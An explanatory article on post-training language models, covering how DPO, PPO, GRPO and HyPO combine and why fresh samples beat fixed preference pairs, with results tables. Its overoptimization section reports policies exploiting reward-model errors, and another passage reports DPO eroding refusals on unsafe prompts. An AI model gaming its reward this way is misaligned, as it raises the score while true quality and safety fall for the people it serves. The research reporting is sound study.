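# Combining preference optimization with online reinforcement learning in language-model post-training

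## What do preference optimization and online reinforcement learning each do, and how do they join?

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but is an unreliable assistant. Post-training, the stage that follows, corrects this, largely with judgments about which answers are better than others. Two families of methods use these judgments. Preference optimization trains the model directly on pairs of answers, with one labeled as better. Online reinforcement learning has the model write new answers during training, scores each one, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

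Developers can combine preference optimization and online reinforcement learning in one training run. They can apply one after the other, build preference pairs from answers the model has just written, or keep training the judge that supplies the scores while the model trains. This last option creates a feedback loop, because the judge and the model each change the data the other learns from.

Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A *rollout* is an answer sampled from the policy during training.

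### From demonstrations to preference pairs

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good answers, often from human writers, and train the model to imitate the answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that good demonstrations are expensive and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

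A preference pair records such a comparison. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student asking how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they're busy and let the professor deal with it. A labeller picks the polite one, which becomes the chosen answer $y_w$ (for "wins"), and the rude one becomes the rejected answer $y_l$. The label only ranks the two answers, so, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chosen answer can be wrong as long as the alternative is worse.

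To learn from pairs, one needs a rule that connects a hidden quality score with the labels. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the labeller picks each half the time. The labeller picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time if it leads by one point and 95% of the time if it leads by three. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who wins.

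Only the gap between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. DPO depends on this property, which also means that we cannot learn from pairs how good an answer is in absolute terms. The model also assumes that one number per answer explains all the labels, so it cannot represent circular preferences or groups of labellers with opposite tastes.

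A *reward model* is a network that learns $r$ from preference pairs. Developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that outputs a single number, and minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score increases relative to the rejected answer's.

### One objective for both methods

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to make the policy's average score as high as possible. That is risky, since the reward model has learned only from answers of a certain kind and can be badly wrong about others. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the SFT model from which training started:

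$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term contains the KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. It is zero when the policy and reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours answers to which the reference model gives low probability. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for including it. The penalty keeps the policy among answers that the reward model scores accurately, and it preserves variety, whereas a policy trained only to maximize the score might collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

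The two families share this objective. Online reinforcement learning maximizes it by trial and error. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the most widely used preference optimization loss, is derived from the objective's exact solution.

### How DPO follows from the objective

Fix one prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. The objective is then a sum over all possible answers:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

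Now define a candidate policy that takes the reference model and multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

$Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

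Substituting this expression for $r(y)$ back into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The policy does not affect $Z$, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

The solution was known before DPO, and on its own it is of little practical use, because computing $Z$ means summing over every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues put the formula for $r(y)$ to work instead. The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt. In the subtraction, $Z$ cancels. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, fit the labels by maximum likelihood, and the result is the DPO loss:

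$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, but it replaces the learned score with the *implicit reward* $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. The policy is therefore also a reward model, and every update to one updates the other.

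For example, let $\beta$ be 0.1, and suppose the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The policy then makes the chosen answer about 7.4 times as probable as the reference model does, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the gap is 0.3 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3) \approx 0.554$. The loss was $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ at the start of training, when the policy and reference model were identical.

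The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, so pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly count for more. The weight is 0.43 in the example, and it would be 0.57 if the implicit reward had ranked the pair wrongly by the same margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

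The loss also doesn't detect when both answers become less probable than they were under the reference model. Log-ratios of −1 and −4, for example, give the same gap of 0.3 and the same loss of 0.554. The lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair, so the DPO loss can fall while the policy moves toward text that no labeller has compared. This is why coverage, the extent to which the pairs contain the answers a policy may come to produce, matters so much for training on a fixed dataset. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*: no theorem establishes how much expected reward will rise for a given fall in the DPO loss.

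### REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

Online reinforcement learning works on the objective without solving it. The difficulty is that an answer is a string of discrete tokens, so one cannot differentiate the score back through the sampled text. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, gets around this with an identity:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

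Online reinforcement learning with policy gradients samples answers from the policy, scores them, and raises each answer's log-probability in proportion to its score. This gives an estimate of the gradient of the expected score that is right on average but very noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the score reduces the noise. It doesn't change the average, because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ averages to zero over the policy's own answers. The score minus the baseline is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an answer did than expected. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the form $\mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat A_t]$, which applies the same rule one action at a time. For a language model, the action is the next token and the state is everything before it.

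Writing answers is slow, so it would help to use each batch for several updates. But after the first update the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), handles this with the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability under the current policy and under the policy that wrote it. It maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)$$

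With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, clipping stops a token with a positive advantage from contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a token with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. The minimum makes the clip one-sided, so a token with a negative advantage that has become *more* probable still gets the full correction.

In language-model training, PPO computes advantages with a value model, a second network that predicts the reward still to come and is usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that the value model takes a lot of memory and is hard to train to be accurate at every token, because the reward model normally scores only the finished answer.

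The same paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which throws the value model out. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores them all, and uses the group's average as the baseline. Every token in answer $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but moves the KL penalty from the per-token reward into the loss, where each token contributes $u - \log u - 1$ with $u = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, which is never negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64 samples per prompt.

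Suppose a group has four answers to a maths problem and a checker scores them 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5, so the advantages before scaling are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5, so dividing by it gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The division can increase an advantage much more when most answers get the same score. A lone correct answer among 64 has an advantage of 0.98 before scaling and 7.9 after it. Lanchantin and colleagues leave the division out. If all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

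DPO could also use those four answers. A correct answer picked at random as the chosen response and an incorrect one picked at random as the rejected response form a preference pair without a human labeller. Lanchantin and colleagues built their maths pairs this way, and they too had to skip prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong.

### Three choices that people run together

The maths example shows that the choice between DPO and GRPO is separate from where the answers come from and how they are judged. People often talk as if DPO meant training on an old dataset with human labels, and GRPO meant training on fresh answers with an automatic score. *DeepSeekMath* makes the separation explicit by writing the gradients of SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO in one common form, in which the methods differ by data source, reward function and algorithm. Three choices matter for training that combines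 the two families.

Two choices in post-training are the loss, which turns samples and judgments into an update, and the source of the samples. *On-policy* data are answers written by the current policy, and *off-policy* data are answers written by an older policy or another model. Lanchantin and colleagues vary the source with a parameter $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model copy that writes the answers. Training is *online* when $s = 1$ and *offline* when $s$ is infinite, meaning the copy is never refreshed. Training with any finite $s$ above 1 is *semi-online*.

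The remaining choice is whether the reward source stays fixed or is updated during training. A checker that compares answers with a known solution supplies a *verifiable reward* and never changes. A reward model can be frozen for the whole run or updated with new comparisons along the way.

| Set-up | Loss | Who writes the answers | Source of reward or labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO in its original form (Rafailov and colleagues) | DPO | The SFT model, before training | Fixed set of human labels |
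| Online DPO (Lanchantin and colleagues) | DPO | The current policy | Fixed reward model or answer checker |
| GRPO, basic form (*DeepSeekMath*) | GRPO | The current policy | Fixed reward model |
| GRPO, iterative form (*DeepSeekMath*) | GRPO | The current policy | Reward model retrained between rounds |

The terms "online" and "on-policy" are each used in more than one sense. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses "online" for algorithms that can request new preference labels during training, so the term covers the labels as well as the samples. A run with a frozen reward model and a run that keeps collecting new human judgments can therefore both be called "online". In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" means that the data comes from the most recent version of the policy, but for preference data, according to Lambert, it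 often means only that the answers come from the current family of models.

### The loop, and what goes wrong in it

Preference optimization and online reinforcement learning form a loop when the samples are fresh and the reward source is also being trained. The policy writes answers, and people, a checker or another model compare them to produce labelled pairs. These pairs update the reward model, whose scores then train the policy, or update the policy directly through a loss such as DPO. The updated policy writes different answers, which are compared to form the next round's pairs.

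The loop exists because a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy trains against it. A policy that maximizes the reward model's score will find answers that the model scores too highly. The result is *overoptimization*, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition that counts only the regime in which a higher score means lower true reward.

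The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are too expensive for fine-grained curves, so they let a *gold reward model* with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs, most of which served to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the policies then trained against those. The gold score went up at first and later came down. For reinforcement learning it followed

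$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the policy's distance from its starting point and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. By this formula the gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and a policy that goes $e \approx 2.7$ times as far has lost the whole gain. Reinforcement learning is not even necessary for the effect. Gao and colleagues saw it also when they left the policy alone, sampled many answers and kept the one with the highest score.

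In their runs, a stronger KL penalty stopped the policy earlier but did not measurably raise the gold score it reached at a given distance from the initial policy. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. If the result holds more widely, the penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward model but does not help the policy improve more for the same amount of change.

Dropping the separate reward model does not remove the problem, because the implicit reward is fitted to the same finite set of pairs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites 2024 work that found the same rise and fall in direct preference methods.

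### How the loop came and went

This loop predates the language models now trained with it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots using people's comparisons of pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. Three processes ran at the same time: the policy acted and learned from the predicted reward, people compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far. Results were poor when the team collected all the comparisons at the beginning instead. In Pong, such an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

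Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the loop to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. To test for overoptimization without a gold model, they split their comparisons in two, trained a reward model on each half, then trained the policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples and then diverged, with the reward model used in training giving higher scores. This test can miss errors that both reward models share. They attributed the divergence to a shortage of comparisons among high-scoring answers. Their remedy was *iterated RLHF*. Roughly every week, they had crowdworkers compare answers from the best current policy, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and retrained the reward model and then the policy. They called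 this "online" but acknowledged that the usage was unconventional, since each round trained a new model instead of continuing with the old one.

A year later, DPO removed the loop. It trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that it matched or beat PPO on tasks such as summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO's simplicity made it popular, but it also meant that the policy got no feedback on its own outputs during training.

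Developers soon began restoring parts of the loop. Some ran DPO in rounds, generating new answers from the latest policy each time. *DeepSeekMath* retrained its reward model on the policy's own samples and mixed in 10% of older data. By 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues were running DPO with new answers generated at every update, but they kept their checker and reward model fixed throughout.

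## When do fixed preference pairs fall short of fresh samples?

When DPO trains on fixed pairs, what happens to every answer outside them depends on how the network generalizes, and a small example shows how much that leaves open. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and every pair in the dataset records that A beat B. Here are the reference model and two policies that training might produce:

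| | A | B | C | DPO loss at β = 0.1 | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy P | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.626 | 0.17 |
| Policy Q | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.626 | 2.00 |

Policies P and Q both make answer A four times as probable as answer B, so their DPO loss is the same. A developer would want P. Q produces answer C 95% of the time, and nobody has judged C, which could be the best of the three answers or nonsense.

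Sampling from the policy reveals the difference. Of 100 answers drawn from Q, about 95 would be C, each with a log-ratio of 2.25 against the reference model. The average log-ratio over the samples estimates the KL divergence without any labels. Online reinforcement learning includes a penalty on this divergence in its objective, so it penalizes moving to Q, while DPO on fixed pairs does not.

The penalty doesn't measure how good C is, and training a reward model on the same pairs provides no evidence about C either. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the reward of one reference answer can make the best-fitting reward unique, but in this dataset that would still leave C's reward undetermined. If the reward model scored C half a point above A and B, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would write C 94% of the time. Only comparisons that include C would show whether it deserves that score, and some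 methods deliberately look for such informative comparisons.

### How much coverage each method needs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) formalized this intuition as theorems in *The Importance of Online Data*. They treat a whole answer as a single action and assume that the reference model generates the answers in the pairs and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a bounded true reward. They judge a policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty, and they measure coverage by the largest value of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$.

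*Global coverage* means that this ratio stays below some constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ for every policy, prompt and answer. It holds if the reference model gives every possible answer a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. *Local coverage* requires a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

For DPO, Song and colleagues assume that the implicit reward is accurate on average over the reference model's answers, with mean squared error $\varepsilon$. This assumption favors DPO, since only differences between rewards can be learned from preference pairs. Under global coverage, the DPO policy then falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Without global coverage, there is no guarantee, because some policy meets the accuracy condition and still has an objective value of minus infinity.

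The proof also uses three answers, but the reference model gives the third a probability of zero. Suppose the implicit rewards of the other two are each 0.01 too low. At β = 0.1, their probabilities shrink by a factor of $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that gradient descent will reach it.

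The failure in the table above is milder than the one in the theorem's counterexample, where no amount of data from the reference model would help. In the table, the reference model writes C 10% of the time, so C would appear in 19% of newly sampled pairs, and if C were bad, labels on those pairs would soon count against Q. Real language models fall between the two cases. They give almost any string a nonzero probability, but for long answers that probability can be so small that $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ becomes too large for the bound to be useful.

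For online reinforcement learning, Song and colleagues need only local coverage and a bound $R'$ on the absolute value of the learned reward. The optimal policy for that reward then has a KL divergence of at most $2R'/\beta$ from the reference model, so coverage is needed only for policies within that distance. They justify the bound by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize reward-model scores, whereas DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio with no natural bound. If the learned reward were unbounded, the online method would fail on the same counterexample.

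The guarantee can be loose. With $R' = 1$ and β = 0.1, the KL bound is 20, but no policy over A, B and C can have a KL divergence above about 2.3 from the reference model, so every policy satisfies the bound. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that the probability ratio can be exponentially large even when the KL divergence is bounded. Their online bound is never worse than their offline bound given equally accurate rewards, but how much better it is depends on the problem.

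### HyPO adds fresh samples without labels

If the missing KL control explains DPO's weakness, one could try adding it back. Song and colleagues do this with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{fixed pairs}) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of fixed preference pairs. It also samples new answers from the current policy and lowers the log-probability of each in proportion to its log-ratio against the reference model. This is the REINFORCE update with the negative log-ratio as the reward. It needs no labels for the new answers, no reward model and no value model but, unlike DPO, it spends compute on generating text during training. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.64 for policy P and 0.83 for policy Q, so the two policies are no longer tied.

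Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging them, and on general chat.

| Model and measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, summarization win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B, KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summarization win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2.0 length-controlled win rate | 28.4% | 30.7% |
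| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MT-Bench average | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The drop in KL divergence is large for both Pythia models. The win-rate gain for the smaller model is less certain, since it comes from three runs per method with standard deviations of about 2.4 points. On MT-Bench, a multi-turn chat test, the model scored 8.10 before this training, so HyPO mostly avoided the damage that DPO did.

HyPO still had a lower summarization win rate than PPO had achieved in earlier work with a similar set-up. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory leaves out part of what online reinforcement learning does, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better.

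### When the chosen answer loses probability

Under policy Q, the probability of A also falls from 0.45 to 0.04, even though A is the chosen answer in every pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*, in which the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers both fall. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

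DPO can make the preferred response less likely, even in about the simplest setting possible. In one experiment, models went through a short round of SFT and then DPO on a single prompt that called for a one-token reply. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants of the same word, such as lowercase "yes".

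This happens because a language model scores each possible next token by multiplying that token's vector by a hidden vector, which represents the text so far. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose these vectors are single numbers measuring negativity, with "Yes" at −2, "No" at 2 and "Never" at 3. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is 2 − 3 = −1, so training lowers the hidden number. A step of size 0.1 lowers the score of "No" by 0.2 and that of "Never" by 0.3. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 0.2.

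This toy version moves only the hidden vector, while the theorems of Razin and colleagues let the token vectors change too. They assume training on one pair in infinitesimally small steps, and they treat every hidden vector as a free parameter instead of the output of a shared network. Under those assumptions, the chosen token loses more probability the more its vector aligns with the rejected token's. For longer answers, similar hidden vectors matter as well. Razin and colleagues measure this with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

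$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors along the chosen and rejected answers.

The assumptions behind the CHES score are strong, but the score was predictive on real networks. Razin and colleagues took groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores from a standard preference dataset and ran DPO on each group. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores. Edit distance, a simpler measure of how similar two texts are, did not predict this drop.

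Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two replies to each of a set of unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as better, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For over 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so training mostly taught the model to prefer one refusal over another, and probability shifted toward compliant replies. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

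The model wrote all of these answers itself just before training, so starting with on-policy pairs is not enough. The two answers in each pair also need to differ in the quality that training is meant to improve.

A falling probability for chosen answers isn't always a bad sign. If both answers in a pair are mediocre, training should lower the probability of both. Song and colleagues simulated 100 answers described by 16 shared features and labelled comparisons among only 50 of them. Both DPO and an online method lowered the probability of the chosen answers and raised the probability of the best answer, which was not in the data. When they removed the shared features, so that learning about one answer carried no information about another, DPO still moved probability to unseen answers but had no basis for picking good ones.

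### Is coverage the whole explanation?

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to separate coverage from other causes of the gap. They trained policies with IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss, either on fixed pairs or on pairs sampled from the current policy. They labelled the sampled pairs with a proxy preference model trained on the fixed pairs, and evaluated the results with an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model. In most runs, the policy and proxy each had 770 million parameters.

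At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally gave better answers, and its peak performance was higher on all four datasets. The tuning favoured offline training, since the team searched over its settings but used one fixed setting for online training.

They then saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained offline on them. The shuffled data had the same coverage as the online run, yet on most tasks the results were barely better than those of ordinary offline training. The exception was the Chat Arena dataset, where the shuffled pairs closed much of the gap between offline and online training. Light shuffling did no harm, so the samples need not be perfectly fresh.

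Training on better answers didn't fix the problem either. Tang and colleagues trained a model offline on pairs written by the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, but the model was only slightly better than the SFT model. Pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the SFT model itself. This makes sense if a policy learns little from DPO-style losses when it would hardly ever write either answer in a pair.

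These results show that coverage alone does not fully explain the gap, but they do not refute the coverage theorems. The theorems assume an accurate reward and do not model the training process, whereas Tang and colleagues ran a few thousand gradient steps, for which the order of the data matters. The coverage explanation fit some of their other runs better. When they replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better answer in each pair, training on shuffled data matched online training. With larger policies, of up to 11 billion parameters, training on shuffled data also came closer to online training on two of three tasks. All of these models are small by current standards, so the trend with policy size deserves some weight.

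### In theory the two routes should tie

Any advantage for fresh samples is puzzling when a reward model labels them. The reward model learned from the same pairs that DPO uses, so the new samples add no human judgment. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that under ideal conditions DPO and online training with the reward model lead to the same policy.

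Optimizing a policy against a reward model gives the same policy as fitting one directly to the pairs under certain assumptions. The key assumption is that the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of reward functions, where a policy's reward for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. The simplest version of the result also assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and it replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness. The version for DPO with a reference model adds the assumption that the policy class contains the best-fitting policies over all possible policies, both with and without the reference term.

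Neither result depends on how many pairs there are or what they cover. This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, but they assume a cap on the learned reward but not on DPO's implicit reward, so the two classes are no longer equal. Without that cap, a reward model can overrate C just as DPO can.

The tie can also break when one class is too limited to fit the truth. Take a made-up prompt with a short, a medium and a long answer. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and β is 1. Labels are unlimited, but 90% of the comparisons are between short and medium, with the rest split evenly between the other two pairings. A restricted model can learn only one rule, that each step up in length changes the score by the same amount. The numbers below are true reward minus the KL penalty:

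| | Unrestricted policy | Restricted policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Unrestricted reward model** | Both routes 0.45 | DPO 0.13, reward-model route 0.33 |
| **Restricted reward model** | DPO 0.45, reward-model route 0.13 | Both routes 0.13 |

DPO trains a restricted policy mostly on cases where the longer answer is better, so the policy writes the long answer 58% of the time. An accurate reward model would reveal this mistake once the policy sampled long answers. But if the reward model is restricted and the policy is flexible, training with the reward model introduces the bias, and DPO does better.

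When both are restricted in the same way, they tie, as the theorem requires, and neither does well. Even then, new human labels on the policy's own answers would help. As the policy wrote more long answers, more of the comparisons would be between long and medium answers, and DPO would settle at 0.33, the best the restricted policy can do.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Developers usually build the reward model and the policy from the same network, so neither has an obvious advantage in capacity. Swamy and colleagues reproduced this setup with Pythia models on the summarization task. They trained a policy with DPO and a separate reward model, both from the same SFT checkpoint and the same preference pairs. For the online version, they sampled 25 answers per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the top and bottom answers. They did only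 one round of sampling, so the answers were fresh only at the start of the round.

Only the data differed, and the online version performed clearly better. Even a policy already trained with offline DPO improved after a round of training with the reward model, without new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues then considered possible explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, though it should have helped if extra samples merely made optimization easier. The improvement over offline DPO remained when all the pairs came from one SFT model, so it doesn't seem to arise because reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. Weak KL control couldn't explain the gap either, because both versions used the same penalty.

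They did find that an ordinary reward model was better than a policy used as a reward model at predicting held-out preferences and at picking the best of many sampled answers. Tang and colleagues had similarly found that their preference models classified pairs more accurately than policies of the same size. Among the policies, though, more accurate classification did not mean better answers. Offline policies classified the fixed pairs with 60–70% accuracy and online policies did slightly worse than chance, but the online policies wrote better answers.

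Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that there is a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that for many problems it is simpler to recognize a good answer than to produce one. In a maze, for example, a judge needs to learn only that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. Similarly, in text generation, the probability of each token has to reflect how good all the possible continuations are, while a reward model scores only the finished answer.

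On this account, the reward model first learns a simple rule for judging responses, and reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning is equivalent to fitting the pairs within this smaller set, provided that the policy class can represent the optimum for the simple reward and that the best policy in the set corresponds to a simple reward. They rely on other research into why large networks generalize, rather than on a proof, for the claim that neural networks prefer simple rules.

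If the hypothesis is right, online training should lose its advantage when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. With two-word summaries, online DPO gained only about one percentage point in win rate over offline DPO. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a particular reference summary. Judging by this score requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. In this test, online DPO had no advantage over offline DPO.

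Both tests fit the hypothesis, but each has another possible explanation. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries, so fixed pairs cover them better, and the coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have been inaccurate. Better support comes from the paper's finding that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which is expected if judging summaries is simple.

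Training on fixed preference pairs trailed training on fresh samples by about 10 to 12 points of win rate at every dataset size tested. More data should eventually close this gap, since enough pairs would teach the policy everything directly. The gap is expected to be wider on tasks that require long-range planning.

### A research agent trained only on fixed data

Deep research agents, which search the web over many steps to answer hard questions, are a natural place to look for that wider gap. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OffSeeker* that such agents don't need online reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B on 33,000 filtered research sessions, then ran DPO on about 21,000 pairs. Their closest competitor in size, WebExplorer-8B, used online reinforcement learning.

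| Benchmark | OffSeeker after SFT | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

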